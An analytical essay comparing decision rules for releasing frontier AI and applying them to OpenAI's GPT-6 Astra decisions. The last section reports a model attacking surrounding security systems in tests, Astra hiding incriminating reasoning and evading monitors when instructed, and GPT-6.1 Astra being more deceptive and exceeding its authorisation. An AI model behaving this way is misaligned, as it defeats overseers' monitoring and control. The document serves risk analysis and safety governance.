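Failures that nobody has thought of cause a similar problem because the network has no node for them. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend leaving an ample buffer for such risks. Suppose unlisted causes are as likely as the fault to lead to uncontained harm, and again do so five times less often under restricted release. They then subtract 10 from the expected utility of full release and 2 from that of restricted release, the same amounts as the one-in-a-million disaster, so holding back is best. Restricted release is therefore the right choice only if the developer believes it has listed more than about half of the risk.

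This objection applies equally to any rule that relies on a list of failures. But it does favour options that the developer can reverse, because withdrawing a system also works against failures whose causes nobody foresaw.

### The rival rules applied to the example

The table applies each rule to the developer's choice with illustrative settings.

| Rule | What it needs | Result in the example |
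|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | probabilities and utilities | restricted release |
| Risk limit of 1 in 1,000 a year for uncontained harm | the probability of that harm | no full release; either of the others |
| Reducing risk until the cost is over three times the gain | probabilities, utilities and the factor of three | holding back |
| Minimax regret, fault probability between 0.005 and 0.08 | a range of probabilities, and utilities | restricted release |
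| Safety case for the same 1 in 1,000 limit | an argument that the option meets the limit | the same as the risk limit, if reviewers accept the argument |

**Risk limits** are simple to state and don't require the developer to value the harm for each release, but somebody has to choose the number. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses a sample limit of one in ten million a year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. If uncontained harm killed 5,000 people, the risk from restricted release would be 4,000 times this limit. To meet it, the developer would have to put the probability of the fault below 1 in 200,000 instead of 1 in 50, which no ordinary amount of testing could support.

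The developer also has to decide which estimate the limit applies to. Under restricted release, the chance of uncontained harm is 0.0007 using the average of the three experts' figures for the fault, which is below the limit of 1 in 1,000, but 0.0016 using expert C's figure, which exceeds it.

Risks that are each within their own limit can also add up to a large total risk. Ten kinds of disaster, each with a probability just under a limit of 1 in 1,000, together give about a 1 in 100 chance of at least one. Ziosi and colleagues found that AI developers mostly judge risks one at a time in their frameworks, and that it is unclear how developers should judge the total.

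The **as low as reasonably practicable** (ALARP) principle requires an operator to keep reducing a risk until the cost of further reduction is grossly disproportionate to the gain in safety. In the usual version, some risks are too high to justify, some are low enough to accept, and the principle applies to those in between.

Halving the monitoring's failure rate under restricted release would be worth 0.99, or about $10 million a year. A developer that maximised expected utility would pay up to that amount for the improvement. If "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the gain, ALARP would require the developer to pay up to about $30 million a year.

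Holding back also reduces risk. Compared with restricted release, it gives up benefits of 4 to avoid an expected loss of 2.08, a ratio of 1.9. Because this ratio is below three, a developer using a factor of three has to hold back. A factor of three gives the same answers as expected utility with every loss tripled. A developer that applied the factor to its safeguards but not to the release itself would value the same harm differently in the two decisions.

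Under a related rule, "globally at least equivalent", a decision maker may accept a new risk if they have reduced risk by at least as much elsewhere. The rule suits a system that helps both attackers and defenders, but it doesn't count benefits other than safety.

**Minimax regret** requires explicit utilities but not a single probability, which is attractive when the experts differ by a factor of 16. However, removing an option the rule didn't favour can change its recommendation, even if the remaining options stay the same. When full release is an option, restricted release has the smallest worst regret (4.32, against 7.40 for holding back). If a regulator then forbids full release, the worst regret for holding back falls to 3.48, because the best alternative it could miss is now restricted release, and the rule favours holding back instead.

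A **safety case** is an argument that a system meets an objective. Unlike the other rules, it requires the objective to be set separately. Buhl and colleagues describe its four parts as the objectives, the arguments, the evidence, and the scope in which the case holds. The developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and the decision maker receives both the case and the review. The system is considered unsafe until the argument is convincing.

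A safety case has the advantage of putting the burden of proof on the developer. It can also include evidence that is hard to express as a probability, such as a formal proof. But it doesn't account for benefits, so it can't be used to choose between two options that are both safe enough.

Critics also doubt that safety cases reliably find problems. Touzet and colleagues cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who argues that people trying to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and that a persuasive argument can hide failures nobody examined. In the example, a safety case that used the 1% monitoring failure rate from fault-free systems would give a 1 in 10,000 chance of uncontained harm under full release. This would easily meet a 1 in 1,000 limit, although the true chance is 1 in 500.

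Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. Touzet and colleagues suggest using a risk model as evidence within a safety case. A reviewer could then check the model's assumption about how the fault affects the monitoring, as well as the percentage the model produces.

### Limits first, then expected utility

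A decision maker can combine risk limits with expected utility by first removing every option that breaks a limit, then choosing the remaining option with the highest expected utility. A limit of 1 in 1,000 for uncontained harm rules out full release, and restricted release has an expected utility 1.92 higher than holding back.

The limit makes no difference in this case, since expected utility alone gives the same answer, but it matters when the benefits are larger. If a new version doubles them, full release is worth 9.6 and restricted release 5.92, but the limit still forbids full release. Following the limit then costs 3.68, or about $37 million a year. The developer can publish that figure so that people can argue about whether the extra protection is worth it. If the system passes the test that catches 80% of faults, the chance of uncontained harm under full release falls to about 1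 in 2,300, and the limit allows full release again.

A strict enough risk limit can also keep rare, extreme losses from dominating the expected utility calculation. If a system has at most a one in ten million chance of causing a loss of 10 million, that loss reduces the expected utility of full release by at most 1, which is too little to outweigh a benefit of 10 by itself. However, it is difficult to show that a system meets such a limit.

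Touzet and colleagues make a stricter proposal. They studied nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probabilities with fixed requirements. Nuclear engineers have to show that the emergency cooling would prevent core damage after a major pipe break, even if the worst single failure of a safety system happened at the same time. An aircraft must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off. Both are pass-or-fail requirements that apply however unlikely the event is. Touzet and colleagues want the same for AI, with firm guarantees against the most severe harms, whose probability they say must be zero, and probabilities for everything else.

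The comparison slightly overstates what the other industries can guarantee. The aircraft requirement guarantees survival after one engine failure, but not after every possible combination of failures, so the probability of a crash isn't zero. Engineers can guarantee only that the design withstands a specified list of events.

For advanced AI, Touzet and colleagues concede that nobody can yet give even this kind of guarantee. A general-purpose system can behave in too many ways to list completely, it may find a way around a rule, and nobody can safely stage a real loss of control to study it. They also suspect that systems will become dangerous enough to need guarantees at about the same point as they become too capable to evaluate properly. On a strict reading, the proposal therefore bars any system that could plausibly cause the worst harms until researchers learn how to verify it. Touzet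 and colleagues call for urgent research on verification and leave the acceptable level of risk to policymakers.

### What developers and the law use now

AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are based on what a system can do rather than how likely it is to cause harm. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* lists those for cyberattacks as of January 2026. The company Magic, for example, had a threshold for a model that makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find new vulnerabilities or break critical infrastructure. Meta defined its thresholds by outcomes, such as the fully automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged the risk but had set no threshold.

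Ziosi and colleagues found that some developers require release or development to halt when a system crosses a capability threshold, while others require stronger safeguards. Developers also often leave out a safety margin for errors in their own tests. In aviation, by contrast, the regulator sets the same acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents for every manufacturer.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring a risk model. Developers that sign it agree to model systemic risks, set criteria for accepting them, include a safety margin, and give their reasons for going ahead with a release. If a risk is unacceptable, they have to add safeguards, stop the release or withdraw the system. But Ziosi and colleagues point out that the risk estimate can take almost any suitable form, from a probability distribution to a label such as "moderate".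 A developer can therefore comply without putting a value on harm or benefit.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish their framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their assessments when they release a new model. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It doesn't set a maximum probability for such an incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document, explains how the company meets both sets of rules and includes risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control.

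### OpenAI's decisions on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A model with "Critical" capability also needs such safeguards during development. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides.

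Much depends on what "sufficiently" means, but the rule doesn't attach a probability to it. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly, in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, that the framework doesn't commit OpenAI to any safeguards.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level, for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the September release, reported that the company had delayed parts of the work to strengthen its safeguards and now considered them sufficient. It chose a restricted release in which most users would get a version with tight limits on cybersecurity work, and a small group of testers would get the advanced capabilities first. OpenAI expects such models to benefit defenders by helping them find weaknesses before attackers do.

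An analyst could enter some of the evidence directly into a network. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The 8.5% that Astra did not refuse would still have to get past OpenAI's other safeguards. As with the monitoring in the example, the analyst would need the failure rate of those safeguards on these requests, not their overall failure rate.

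OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing a very hard assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. According to a note added to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after the release, an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

The release also had a drawback that resembles the network's arrow from the fault to the monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests where the model was instructed to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall. In a network,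 Astra's greater control over its reasoning would raise the monitoring's failure rate for a model that does misbehave, while its less frequent violations would lower the probability of misbehaviour. Without numbers for both, it isn't clear whether the total risk went up or down.

Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond what it was authorised to do. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and that OpenAI has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. A bar sounds like a risk limit, while Jain's remark about a trade-off sounds more like expected utility, so OpenAI may use a mixture of the two.

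Neither *Path to Astra* nor the *Safety overview* gives a probability of severe harm or a value for any harm or benefit, so outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short or whether a larger benefit would have changed the decision. As of early October 2026, no developer appears to have used explicit utilities in a published decision about releasing an advanced AI system.
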